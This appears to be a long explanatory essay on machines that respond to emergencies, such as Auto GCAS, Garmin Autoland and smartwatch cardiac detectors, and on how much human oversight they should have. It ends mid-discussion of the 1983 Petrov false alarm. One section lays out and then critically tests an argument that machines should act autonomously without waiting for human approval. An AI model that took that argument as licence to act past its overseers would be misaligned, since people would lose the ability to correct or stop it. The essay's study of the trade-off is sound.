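# Machines that respond to emergencies: whether they could know more and act faster than people, and what that means for human oversight

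## What an emergency demands of a responder

To respond to an emergency, someone or something has to notice a sign of danger, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and act to limit the harm. People used to take all of these steps, but machines now take some of them. Airbags inflate without a decision by the driver, sprinklers open when a room gets hot enough, and some wristwatches place an emergency call when the wearer's pulse disappears. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks such as learning, perception and decision-making, could let machines respond to emergencies that no engineer described in advance. A *responder* is the person, machine or combination of the two that chooses and carries out the action.

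Official definitions of an emergency are loose. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, describes an emergency as an imminent, serious situation that requires immediate action, and adds that emergencies recur regularly enough for professionals to prepare for particular types. UNDRR's *Disaster*, a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, notes that people sometimes use "emergency" and "disaster" interchangeably, although "emergency" can also cover lesser events. In deciding who should act, an emergency's size matters less than its three defining features: harm grows with delay, information is incomplete, and some of the available actions are irreversible.

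Cardiac arrest is the clearest example of the harm delay can do. *Just in time* (Somani and Rogers, 2024), a commentary on smartwatch detection, cites earlier research indicating that survival falls by nearly 18% for every minute defibrillation (the electric shock that can restore a normal heart rhythm) is delayed.

Responders also work with partial information. Satellite images can show how far a flood extends, as SAPEA points out, but not how many people there lack safe drinking water. Instruments can mislead as well. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on what staff can do by hand during a fire at a nuclear plant, describes a faulty pressure signal that corrupts a second reading calculated from it. Because the two wrong readings are consistent with each other, the operator may see nothing unusual.

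Some emergencies require decisions that cannot be reversed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) contrasts market crashes that trading algorithms set off, where managers with adequate logs of the trades can often repair the damage, with pacemakers, aircraft and military systems, where action must be rapid and its consequences may be permanent. Waiting can also do permanent harm. A hospital director who evacuates intensive care over a false alarm endangers patients needlessly, but if the fire is real, patients may die while the director waits to be certain.

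### The time budget

The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. A response comes in time only if:

detection time + diagnosis time + decision time + action time < time budget

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses nearly the same calculation. It measures the available time from the cue for an action to when harm would occur if nobody acted. Its "implementation time" includes fetching tools, travelling to the right place, operating the equipment and checking that the action worked. The Commission counts deciding as part of diagnosis, but separating them is useful when a machine is involved, because the machine may diagnose the problem and leave the decision to a person.

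Suppose the cooling pump on a chemical reactor stops. The reaction will run out of control unless a person or machine floods the vessel with cold liquid within 180 seconds.

| Step | Operator | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 s | 5 s |
| Diagnose | 170 s | 10 s |
| Decide | 15 s | 1 s |
| Act | 25 s | 25 s |
| Total | 230 s | 41 s |
| Time budget | 180 s | 180 s |

The operator notices the alarm after 20 seconds and then has to tell a stopped pump from a broken thermometer or a blocked pipe. Detection and diagnosis together take 190 seconds, and the limit passes before the operator has finished diagnosing, so opening the valve faster would not have helped. The machine opens the same valve at the same speed, but it compares all the sensor readings at once and finishes with 139 seconds to spare.

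Suppose an upstream gauge shows that a flood will cut a river town's only road in six hours. A duty officer needs 10 minutes to notice the reading, 40 to check it against rainfall and other gauges, and 30 to decide on an evacuation, which takes another 150. The town would be evacuated after 230 minutes. If a machine completed the first three steps in 4 minutes, the evacuation would be finished after 154. Both times are well within the 360 minutes available. The 76 minutes saved may be worth having, but that saving is not enough to determine who should decide. The officer could spend another hour telephoning villages upstream and still be in time.

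A real response needs a time margin on top of the sum. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission separates feasible actions from reliable ones. An operator who succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that an action is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. The Commission therefore asks for extra time to cover what a drill leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke near the equipment. It expects a simple analysis to suffice when several hours are available, but much more rigour when the actions are complex and there are tens of minutes at most. It concedes that a yes-or-no calculation may be impossible in such cases. Machines need a margin too. The 41 seconds in the reactor example, for instance, assume that the sensors work and the valve opens.

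People can also shorten the total response time without a machine. The Commission calls an action "reactive" if the crew must first diagnose a change in the plant, and "preventive" if the crew takes it from a list once it has located the fire, with no further diagnosis. A written procedure for preventive actions removes the diagnosis step, where the reactor operator ran out of time, but it means that some of the actions taken turn out to be unnecessary.

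The inequality makes two simplifications. It assumes that harm comes all at once when a deadline passes, which fits the reactor better than cardiac arrest, where the chance of survival falls minute by minute and every second gained has some value. It also measures only time, so a responder that opens the wrong valve after 41 seconds still satisfies it.

### Three kinds of machine responder

An engineered *protective function* is an automatic action with one narrow purpose and fixed rules. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and implantable defibrillators among the devices that leave people no time to intervene, and argues that the consequences of failure require extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. Another example is Auto GCAS, which steers a fighter aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent. SAPEA counts fixed-rule systems as AI only if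 designers combine them with learning or reasoning.

A *trained recogniser* is a system that its developers have taught, using examples, to perform one recognition task. One in Copenhagen analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Shah and colleagues, in *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, describe another that detects loss of pulse with an optical sensor at the wrist. Nobody wrote rules for what a lost pulse looks like in every wearer, so researchers have to measure the system's errors rather than work them out from rules.

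General language models and agents have no single task. A large language model learns from a vast amount of text and produces text in reply to almost any request. An agent, often built around such a model, chooses and carries out a series of actions by itself. Either could be used in an emergency that its makers never considered, which makes these systems attractive but also hard to test. In December 2025 SAPEA still classed agentic AI for decision support in crises as experimental, but satellite image analysis and weather forecasting as established.

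Evidence about one of these kinds does not apply to another without an argument that it should. Airbags' long record of success is no reason to expect a language model to handle a gas leak well, because engineers could specify and test what triggers an airbag. Even within one kind and for one task, researchers need a reason to expect test results to hold in real use. Google Research's *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* explains that researchers cannot just wait for wearers to have cardiac arrests, since capturing hundreds of them would take millions of person-years. Shah and colleagues instead blocked the blood flow in participants' arteries and showed that the resulting signal resembled that of ventricular fibrillation, a common rhythm in cardiac arrest. That resemblance justified testing their algorithm on blocked arteries in place of real cardiac arrests.

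It is unclear how well such arguments hold. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) note that developers of arrest detectors have relied largely on simulated or artificially induced arrests. They give what they believe is the first detailed account of a watch detecting a spontaneous arrest. A single case shows that detection is possible outside the laboratory, but not how often it succeeds. SAPEA similarly notes that a flood forecasting system that performs well in one river basin may fail in another with different hydrology, sensors or historical records.

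### Advisory, veto and autonomous mode

How a machine works is one matter, and how much authority people give it is another. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, lists ten levels of automation, from no assistance at all to action without human involvement. Three arrangements on that scale matter most in an emergency:

- *Advisory mode*: the machine recommends and a person decides.
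- *Veto mode*: the machine acts unless a person stops it within a set time.
- *Autonomous mode*: the machine acts without waiting for a person and reports what it did.

The choice of mode mainly changes the decision time. Suppose the reactor's machine only advises. It takes 15 seconds to detect and diagnose the problem, the operator takes 15 to accept the recommendation, and the valve takes 25. The total is 55 seconds, well within the budget. But if the operator first repeats the diagnosis by hand, that adds 170 seconds and brings the total to 225, which is too late. Advisory mode is fast enough here only if the operator accepts the machine's diagnosis without checking it.

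The Pixel Watch 3 is an everyday example of veto mode. According to Google Research, the watch displays a message that it is checking for a pulse, with a button marked "I'm OK". If the wearer does not respond, the watch shows a countdown and calls the emergency services. Thornber, in *Google's AI Smartwatch Detects Cardiac Arrest with High Accuracy*, reports that the watch takes up to 57 seconds to identify the loss of pulse, then allows 20 seconds for a reply. This wait is meant to prevent calls for people who are well. In every real arrest, however, it uses up 20 seconds of the time budget while the wearer is unable to respond.

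Shneiderman objects to any such single scale because it suggests that more automation always means less human control. He proposes separate scales for automation and human control, and argues that good design can often achieve high levels of both. His objection is persuasive if control includes more than approving each action. *Human oversight* is the ability of people to understand, correct, stop and answer for what a machine does, before, during or after it acts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In autonomous mode, people give up most real-time control over individual actions. They can still exercise systemic oversight, which can prevent the next failure but comes too late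 for the current one.

### Sensitivity, specificity and false alarms

A fast responder must also react to the right events. *Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that a responder recognises, and *specificity* is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves alone. Somani and Rogers report 98% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity for a smartwatch algorithm that Edgar and colleagues developed to detect cardiac arrest. The following table applies those rates to an invented set of 100 real emergencies and 100,000 harmless situations.

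| | Real emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 98 | 100 | 198 |
| No alarm | 2 | 99,900 | 99,902 |
| Total | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |

Just over half of the alarms are false, even though the system is wrong about only one harmless situation in a thousand. If there were 10 real emergencies instead of 100, about ten in every eleven alarms would be false. The share is this high because real emergencies are rare, and a better detector can lower it but not bring it to zero. The FAA therefore advises designers to tell users that false alarms are inevitable where real events are rare. It also warns of a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore the system, distrust it or turn it off.

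Shah and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 67.23% in their test with blocked arteries, so the watch missed about a third of the simulated arrests. They also recorded one unintentional emergency call per 21.67 years of use. Thornber describes false alarms as minimal, which is fair for a single wearer, but at the same rate a million wearers would generate about 46,000 unintentional calls a year.

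Designers can usually increase sensitivity by lowering the alarm threshold, but this reduces specificity. Whether a missed emergency or a false alarm is worse depends on the action that follows. A false alarm does less harm when the response is reversible, as when a dispatcher can recall an ambulance, than when it is not, as when a reactor operator floods a batch and cannot recover it. Both measures also cover only recognition, so a responder that identifies the emergency correctly and then picks the wrong remedy still counts as a success in the table.

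### Who should act?

When harm is growing and nobody has the full picture, one option is to let the machine act, because it may have more relevant knowledge than the people present and can use it before time runs out. Another is to let a person decide and have the machine only advise, because a machine can be quickly and confidently wrong and somebody has to answer for the result. A third is for people to divide authority before an emergency, settling which actions the machine may take alone, which ones a person may veto, and which ones must wait for a human decision.

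## The case for letting the machine act

The argument for letting a machine act without waiting for a person starts from how little of the relevant knowledge any one person has. Suppose a tanker lorry overturns outside a school and a clear liquid runs into the gutter. A chemist at the manufacturer knows that the liquid gives off poisonous gas when it meets water. A retired council engineer knows that the gutter drains into a channel under the playground. A fire officer two counties away once dealt with the same kind of spill using dry sand. The first crew on the scene may know none of this, and could release the gas by hosing the liquid down.

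In full, the argument runs:

1. Many people each hold part of the knowledge that emergencies demand, and few of them are on the scene.
2. A machine can hold all of that knowledge at once.
3. It can retrieve the relevant part without panic or fatigue.
4. It can act within time budgets that people miss.
5. It would therefore respond better than the people present.
6. Making it wait for a person's approval would throw away part of that advantage and cost lives.

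If the argument is sound, machines should respond in autonomous mode wherever they are able to.

Few people would dispute that emergency knowledge is scattered, but a machine can hold at most the part that somebody has recorded. If the engineer never wrote down where the gutter drains, a machine would have no way to learn it. The claim that machines are free from panic and fatigue is easier to accept, since they have no stress hormones and need no sleep. The claim about time holds in the reactor example, where only the machine finished in the time available. Points 5 and 6, however, do not follow from the first four without further assumptions.

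### Four steps that can fail

One such assumption is that a machine that has knowledge will apply it. A machine may have the chemist's warning in its training data and still recommend the hose, because the crew didn't name the liquid in its report. Medical students show the same gap when they pass a written exam and then freeze with their first patient. Researchers have tried to measure this gap in machines by comparing a language model with physicians on emergency department cases.

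The argument also depends on speed leading to better outcomes, which it does only when people lack time. In the flood example, a machine saved 76 minutes that the town did not need. A fast but wrong action can even remove the chance to take the right one. Some people in computer security want automated defence because attacks move too fast for human analysts, but disconnecting a hospital's network within a second helps only if the network is really under attack.

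Making fewer errors on average doesn't by itself make a machine safe to rely on, because the average doesn't show whether many copies will fail at once. Suppose 1,000 chemical plants all face the same kind of emergency on the same day. If each operator gets it wrong one time in 20, about 50 plants have an accident. Now suppose every plant uses a copy of the same machine, which handles 49 out of 50 kinds of emergency perfectly and gets the fiftieth wrong everywhere. Averaged over the 50 kinds, that is 20 accidents a day, far fewer than the operators' 50. But when the fiftieth kind occurs, the result is a *shared failure*, in which all 1,000 plants have accidents on the same day and no neighbouring plant can send help.

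Finally, a machine that beats a person may still do worse than the same machine with a person checking it. Requiring approval costs lives overall only if:

harm from delay + harm from right actions blocked > harm from wrong actions stopped

Suppose a machine chooses wrongly in 20 emergencies out of 1,000, and that every error does equal harm. A checker who catches 10 of those errors but blocks 5 correct actions and delays 2 others past their deadline prevents a net 3 bad outcomes. A checker with the same other results who blocks 15 correct actions adds a net 7. Both checkers could be less accurate than the machine when working alone, so knowing that the machine is more accurate is not enough to predict whether a checker will reduce harm or increase it.

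### Auto GCAS

All four steps look secure when a fighter aircraft is diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot. *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force's magazine, describes a training flight in which a student flew an F-16 through a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity (8 g). The force drained the blood from his brain and he lost consciousness. His aircraft fell from an altitude of more than three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly called "Two recover" over the radio. With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

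O'Sullivan had recognised the emergency and knew the remedy, but he was in another aircraft. Only the student could have approved a recovery, and he had passed out. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved him. The Air Force Research Laboratory, the manufacturer Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, in an account of what appears to be the same flight, adds that the student came round during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

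The system works in a loop that runs throughout the flight:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from GPS and its altitude from the aircraft's own instruments.
2. It projects the flight path ahead, taking into account what the aircraft is able to do at that moment.
3. It compares the projected path with a digital map of the terrain stored on board.
4. If the path leads into the ground, it prompts the pilot to pull away.
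5. If the pilot does nothing, it waits until the last moment at which a recovery would still work, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it hands control back.

Waiting until the last moment sounds reckless, but simple mechanics explain it. The height that an aircraft needs to recover from a dive is roughly:

height = v × t × sin θ + v² × (1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1) × g)

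Here v is the speed, θ the angle of the dive, t the time before the pull begins, n the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Take a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second, with one second to roll the wings level and a 5 g pull. The aircraft loses about 177 metres during the roll and 467 during the pull, so the system can start the recovery as low as about 640 metres above the ground. If a person had to approve the recovery and took three seconds, the aircraft would fall another 530 metres, so the request would have to come at about 1,170 metres. A pilot who practises diving attacks and pulls out at 900 metres would never trigger the automatic system, but would get a request on every run if approval were required. Human approval would therefore either come too late or produce so many needless alarms that pilots would want to switch the system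 off.

According to Shapiro, the designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while the pilot flies low, fires weapons, fights other aircraft or flies in close formation.
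3. *Prevent collisions.*

Preventing crashes is the system's purpose, but it ranks last among the design priorities. The requirements favour doing nothing if a recovery would be dangerous or if the pilot may be flying low deliberately. In effect, the designers accepted that the system might miss some crashes in order to avoid unnecessary interventions. The pilot can also override it.

Engineers had the system fully working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of accident data about disoriented pilots. The figures that eventually persuaded the Air Force emerged after Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed those data in 2003 and noticed that they counted accidents without the hours flown. Once he had added the flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or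 were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives the same share of deaths but attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to these crashes. In both sources, the crashes account for a larger share of deaths than of losses, probably because a pilot who does not see the ground coming does not eject. The laboratory lists loss of consciousness, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload among the causes. In each case the pilot fails to detect or diagnose the danger, so being able to move the controls faster would not help.

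Before the system entered service, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights. If those had been independent trials under realistic conditions, the true failure rate would very probably be below one in 560. They were planned tests, so the figure is only a guide, but few emergency responders of any kind have a comparable test record.

The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. It must date from after July 2020, the month of the most recent confirmed save in the laboratory's earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. Lockheed Martin claims 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. If those collisions cause 75% of all F-16 deaths, the system could prevent nearly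 three in four of the total.

All of these numbers come from organisations that built the system, and none of them includes unnecessary recoveries in service. Even so, a save of this kind is unusually good evidence, because an unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the system. With most safety devices, nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise.

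Taiwan offers a partial comparison, because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls and still lack the system. According to the Taiwanese news report *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (NOWnews, 2026), pilots lost consciousness under high g and died in crashes in 2020 and 2022. In December 2025 another pilot passed out, and his aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a colleague's repeated radio calls woke him. Huang Yangde, a former F-16 instructor quoted in the report, warned against blaming another crash, in January 2026, on the missing system. He pointed out that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it cannot work if that computer fails.

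The F-35 has carried Auto GCAS since 2019. The US Navy will also install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Garmin Autoland

While Auto GCAS supports the argument mainly through speed, Garmin's Emergency Autoland supports it through knowledge, because an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed may fly for hours with nobody aboard who can land it. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the 1999 crash of a Learjet in South Dakota inspired the system. The aircraft lost cabin pressure, its pilots did not answer air traffic controllers for nearly four hours, and all six people on board died.

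The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways Autoland can start. Anyone on board can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and take over if the pilot does not respond. Finally, a loss of cabin pressure can trigger an automatic descent, after which the system again checks for a response before taking over. The two automatic methods are a form of veto mode. Once active, Autoland chooses an airport based on weather, wind and runway length, flies there while avoiding terrain and storms, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it.

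Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, a report in a business aviation magazine, quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, on what happened. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically. Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew a wide circle to line up with the runway, and landed safely.

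On the way, Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" with its position and the number of minutes to landing, although both pilots were conscious. A pilot in another aircraft heard one of them on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask and reporting the loss of pressure. The tower still told other traffic that the King Air had no radio. Autoland had taken the right action, but its diagnosis was wrong because its designers had assumed that nobody would be flying when the message was sent. The error did little harm in this case, but it misled controllers about who was in command.

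The operator said the pilots did not take back control because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. It also cited the system's "binary (all-or-nothing)" design, which meant they could either leave everything to Autoland or cancel it and do everything themselves. They chose to monitor Autoland and stood ready to take over.

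The FAA opened an investigation, according to FlightGlobal, but neither it nor the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, appears to have published findings since. The public account of the flight therefore comes largely from the operator. If the system worked as the FAA describes, it took over only after detecting no response from the pilots, and the public account does not explain why it detected none when both pilots were conscious.

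The landing is valuable evidence that a machine can handle a real emergency from start to finish, but it is very weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails most of the time could still succeed in a single attempt. It also isn't clear that the system saved anyone, since two trained pilots with oxygen might well have landed without help. Even an untrained person sometimes succeeds. In 2024 a passenger safely landed a King Air C90A after the pilot's fatal cardiac arrest, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2026).

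Who else could fly the aircraft also mattered when Garmin had Autoland certified. The Air Current reports that regulators held it to lower standards of reliability than the automatic landing systems of airliners, which need two or three copies of critical equipment. Garmin argued that a flight with incapacitated pilots will probably end badly anyway, so a cheaper system that usually works is a large improvement. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Autoland lands safely 95 times in 100. That is far better than passengers who would manage it 10 times in 100, but two healthy pilots who would manage it 99 times in 100 would have four more crashes per 100 flights if they left it engaged. The King Air's pilots may have been right that ice, mountains and an unexplained fault had made their own odds worse than usual. But whether a machine responds "better than the people present" depends on who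 is present, and Autoland was certified on the assumption that nobody on board was capable of flying the aircraft.

Autoland cannot break off a bad approach and try again. The aircraft's manual does not mention this limit, which would have mattered to pilots supervising the system. According to the FAA's overview, Autoland also does not check for notices of closed runways, other aircraft, or people or vehicles on the runway, and it does not follow controllers' instructions. Controllers know little about such systems, according to IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a working paper for the international controllers' federation.

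Supporters of automation can still use the case. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, told The Air Current that automating every part of a function is "generally safer" because it removes errors in the exchange between person and machine. In 1992, for example, an Airbus crashed in France and killed 87 people, probably because a pilot entered a command while the autopilot was in the wrong mode. If shared control causes mistakes of its own, a human check can add risk as well as reduce it, which gives some support to the sixth point of the argument.

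### Narrow functions and broad ones

Auto GCAS and Autoland are both narrow protective functions. Auto GCAS can recognise one danger, the ground, and has one remedy for it. Autoland handles more variables, but every activation ends in an attempt to land. Neither combines the knowledge of chemists, engineers and fire officers. Their record supports the claims about speed and steadiness in conditions that engineers could describe in advance, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a machine could work out what is leaking from an overturned tanker.

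The reply is that newer systems are broader, and a broader system might overcome most of Autoland's limits. It could read the notice that a runway is closed, understand a controller who tells it to turn left, or ask the two people in oxygen masks whether they want to fly. It could also share the work with them instead of taking full control or none. Narrow functions protect people only from the dangers their engineers anticipated, and there are many emergencies that engineers did not anticipate.

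Aviation's first steps in this direction are modest. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) describes Skyryse's plans for emergency landing software that would work across different aeroplanes and helicopters, whereas Garmin's works only with certain airframes and cockpits. In 2025 Skyryse demonstrated automatic helicopter landings in autorotation, the technique for coming down without engine power. The wider product has no certification or release date, and it would still perform only one task, while general language models and agents can perform many.

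A broad system would address the complaint about coverage, but it would be much harder to test thoroughly, and thorough testing is what made the narrow functions trustworthy. Testers could try one manoeuvre 1,670 times because it was the only one they had to test. A responder that covered 100 kinds of emergency with 20 possible actions would have 2,000 pairings, and testing each of them as often would take more than three million trials. Those trials would still cover only emergencies that somebody had listed, while the attraction of a broad system is that it might handle unlisted ones.

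Here too, supporters can fairly reply that nobody tests human responders on unlisted emergencies either, and that a machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise act, not with a perfect responder. Even a machine with little track record may be a better choice than a frightened passenger or an unconscious pilot. But if the alternative is a trained crew with an hour to spare, the machine has to be better than they are, and the successes of Auto GCAS and Autoland cannot show that it is.

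## The case for leaving the decision to a person

People who want humans to make emergency decisions would limit machines to giving advice. They think of the normal response as one in which a trained crew has an hour to spare and can ask questions, send someone to look and change its mind. They would still allow narrow protective functions such as Auto GCAS, since an unconscious pilot cannot choose anything. Their view mainly concerns decisions that call for interpretation or that endanger some people to protect others.

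Supporters argue that experienced people judge well under pressure, can abandon a procedure that does not fit the situation, and can be held responsible for what they decide.

### What European advisers and emergency services recommend

SAPEA makes the fullest official case for leaving the decision to a person. Its review rates AI highly for repetitive, data-heavy work, such as monitoring hazards or assessing damage from satellite images. It reserves for people moral choices and trade-offs, decisions that depend on local context, crises without precedent, and building trust.

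In December 2025 the EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors responded to the review with a statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025). According to *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*, an interview published by the EU's civil protection network (the UCP Knowledge Network), the advisers stress that the availability of AI tools must not replace inclusive decision-making. SAPEA reports that they also want an inventory of the tools already in use and a risk assessment that compares AI with other options for each task. The recommendations published with the SAPEA review are that authorities should keep people at the centre of decisions, train staff on non-AI tools as well, and consider how else they could use the resources an AI system would need.

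These documents are good evidence of what European advisers recommend, but weaker evidence that people decide better than machines. SAPEA lists support for human judgement among its "deliberate positioning choices", so it is a starting point of the review, not a finding. SAPEA also acknowledges that there appears to be no evidence yet on how much human control different crisis applications need.

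Emergency services have made a more practical case. In *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026) argue that digital systems should support commanders' judgement instead of replacing it. They complain that many tools supply more raw data than anyone at a fire has time to interpret, and assume that commanders compare options step by step. The co-authors include staff of the Vienna Fire Department and the fire service school of Carinthia, in southern Austria. *Resilience in the Age of AI* (2026), a notice from the UK Resilience Academy, which trains emergency planners, calls for keeping accountability and human judgement at the centre of decisions, and lists reduced human oversight during critical incidents as a risk of AI.

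### Judgement

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein worked with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco to interview 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. In more than 80% of the 156 decisions the researchers identified, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and taken the action that went with it. The researchers found signs that a commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12% of the decisions.

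Klein called his explanation the *recognition-primed decision model*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The commander notices cues, such as the colour of the smoke, and matches them to a type of situation.
2. The match suggests what to aim for, what should happen next and what action usually works.
3. The commander runs that one action through in imagination.
4. If it works there, the commander gives the order. If it fails, the commander adjusts it or tries the next most typical action.
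5. If events then depart from what the commander expected, the commander reconsides what kind of situation it is.

This saves time at two points. Recognition shortens the diagnosis, and testing a single option takes less time than ranking several.

In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The fire did not die down as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in a basement that he did not know existed. He had noticed that the fire was not behaving like a small kitchen fire, though he had not worked out why.

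The retired engineer in the tanker example could have written down where the gutter drains, but the lieutenant's knowledge would have been very hard to put into words. SAPEA similarly argues that sensor networks alone cannot capture a community's unspoken knowledge of its own weak spots.

But experienced people's intuitions are not always reliable. In a 2009 paper, Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a prominent critic of expert intuition, agreed that sound intuition requires two conditions. The environment must offer cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A veteran firefighter meets both conditions for house fires, but not for an emergency that happens once in a career. This weakens the argument for relying on human judgement, because the emergencies that give people the most practice also tend to produce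 the most training data. SAPEA finds that AI, too, does best with hazards that recur often in similar settings. Commanders may still have an advantage when the useful cues are ones nobody has recorded, such as heat, sound or a caller's hesitation.

### Novelty

Every procedure rests on assumptions about the situation. A person who sees that one of them is false can drop the procedure and still pursue its purpose. Garmin Autoland could not do this over Colorado, where it kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" although both pilots were awake. SAPEA considers this ability to reframe a problem beyond current AI, and adds that models can be overconfident when the data differ from their training data. It also cites recent progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones, so this limitation may be easing.

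People do not always notice that a situation is new. In 2013 firefighters attended a fire at a fertiliser facility in West, Texas. Kern and colleagues explain that what the crews could see pointed to an ordinary building fire, for which established routine strongly favours going in and attacking the flames. Recognising a familiar kind of fire led them quickly to a response that did not suit the actual danger. Ammonium nitrate stored at the site then detonated and killed several of them. The paper is inconsistent about how much the crews knew about the ammonium nitrate, but it is clear that they did not expect the fire to escalate so quickly.

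The lieutenant's fire behaved strangely in ways he could feel, whereas the fire in West, Texas, seems to have looked ordinary until it was too late. Being able to set a procedure aside helps only if people learn in time that it doesn't fit the emergency. A machine that linked the address to a record of stored chemicals might have warned the firefighters at West, but so might a printed list in the fire engine.

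### Responsibility

Suppose heavy rain has filled a reservoir and weakened its dam. If the operators open the gates, the water will flood a village of 200 people, and some of them will not get out in time. If they keep the gates shut, there is one chance in ten that the dam will break and drown far more people in a town. Better instruments could improve the estimate of one in ten, but they could not settle whether it is right to flood the village to protect the town from a flood that might not happen.

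Supporters of human decision-making hold that the villagers are owed more than a correct calculation. Someone with the authority to choose should be able to give them reasons, answer their questions, and lose office or go to court if the reasons are bad. A machine can produce an explanation, but it cannot be removed from office or taken to court. SAPEA advises against referring morally difficult decisions to AI. It argues that the values at stake are hard to formalise, that AI cannot take part in the democratic debate through which people settle conflicts between those values, and that AI's mandate to make such choices is doubtful. It also warns that people who routinely hand hard choices to language models may lose the skill of making them.

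The argument from responsibility gives strong reasons for people to settle the values, but it does not by itself show that they must do so during the emergency. The operators do not hold a democratic debate while the water is rising. If a parliament had debated the question years earlier and passed a rule, a machine that applied the rule would be carrying out a human choice, and ministers could answer for it. But no rule can cover every case. If the village were hosting a festival that night, with 5,000 visitors asleep in tents, somebody would have to judge whether the rule still fitted, which is the argument from novelty again.

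Unlike the other two arguments, the argument from accountability does not depend on people making better decisions than machines. If a machine operating the gates would save more lives, insisting on a person would mean more deaths, and supporters have to say how many more they would accept. They can reply that accountability saves lives too, because residents may be more willing to leave home when someone they trust tells them to, which researchers could test.

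### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, was responsible for reporting an attack to his superiors. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest", but Petrov told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

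Petrov later explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of the Washington Post. He expected a real first strike to involve a great many missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. A simple calculation shows how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose an officer initially considers an attack and a malfunction equally likely. Suppose also that only 1 real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, but that half of all malfunctions would show about that many. Then:

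odds of an attack = (1/2 × 1/100) : (1/2 × 1/2) = 1 : 50

The probability of an attack falls from 50% to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and Petrov said that he was never completely sure.

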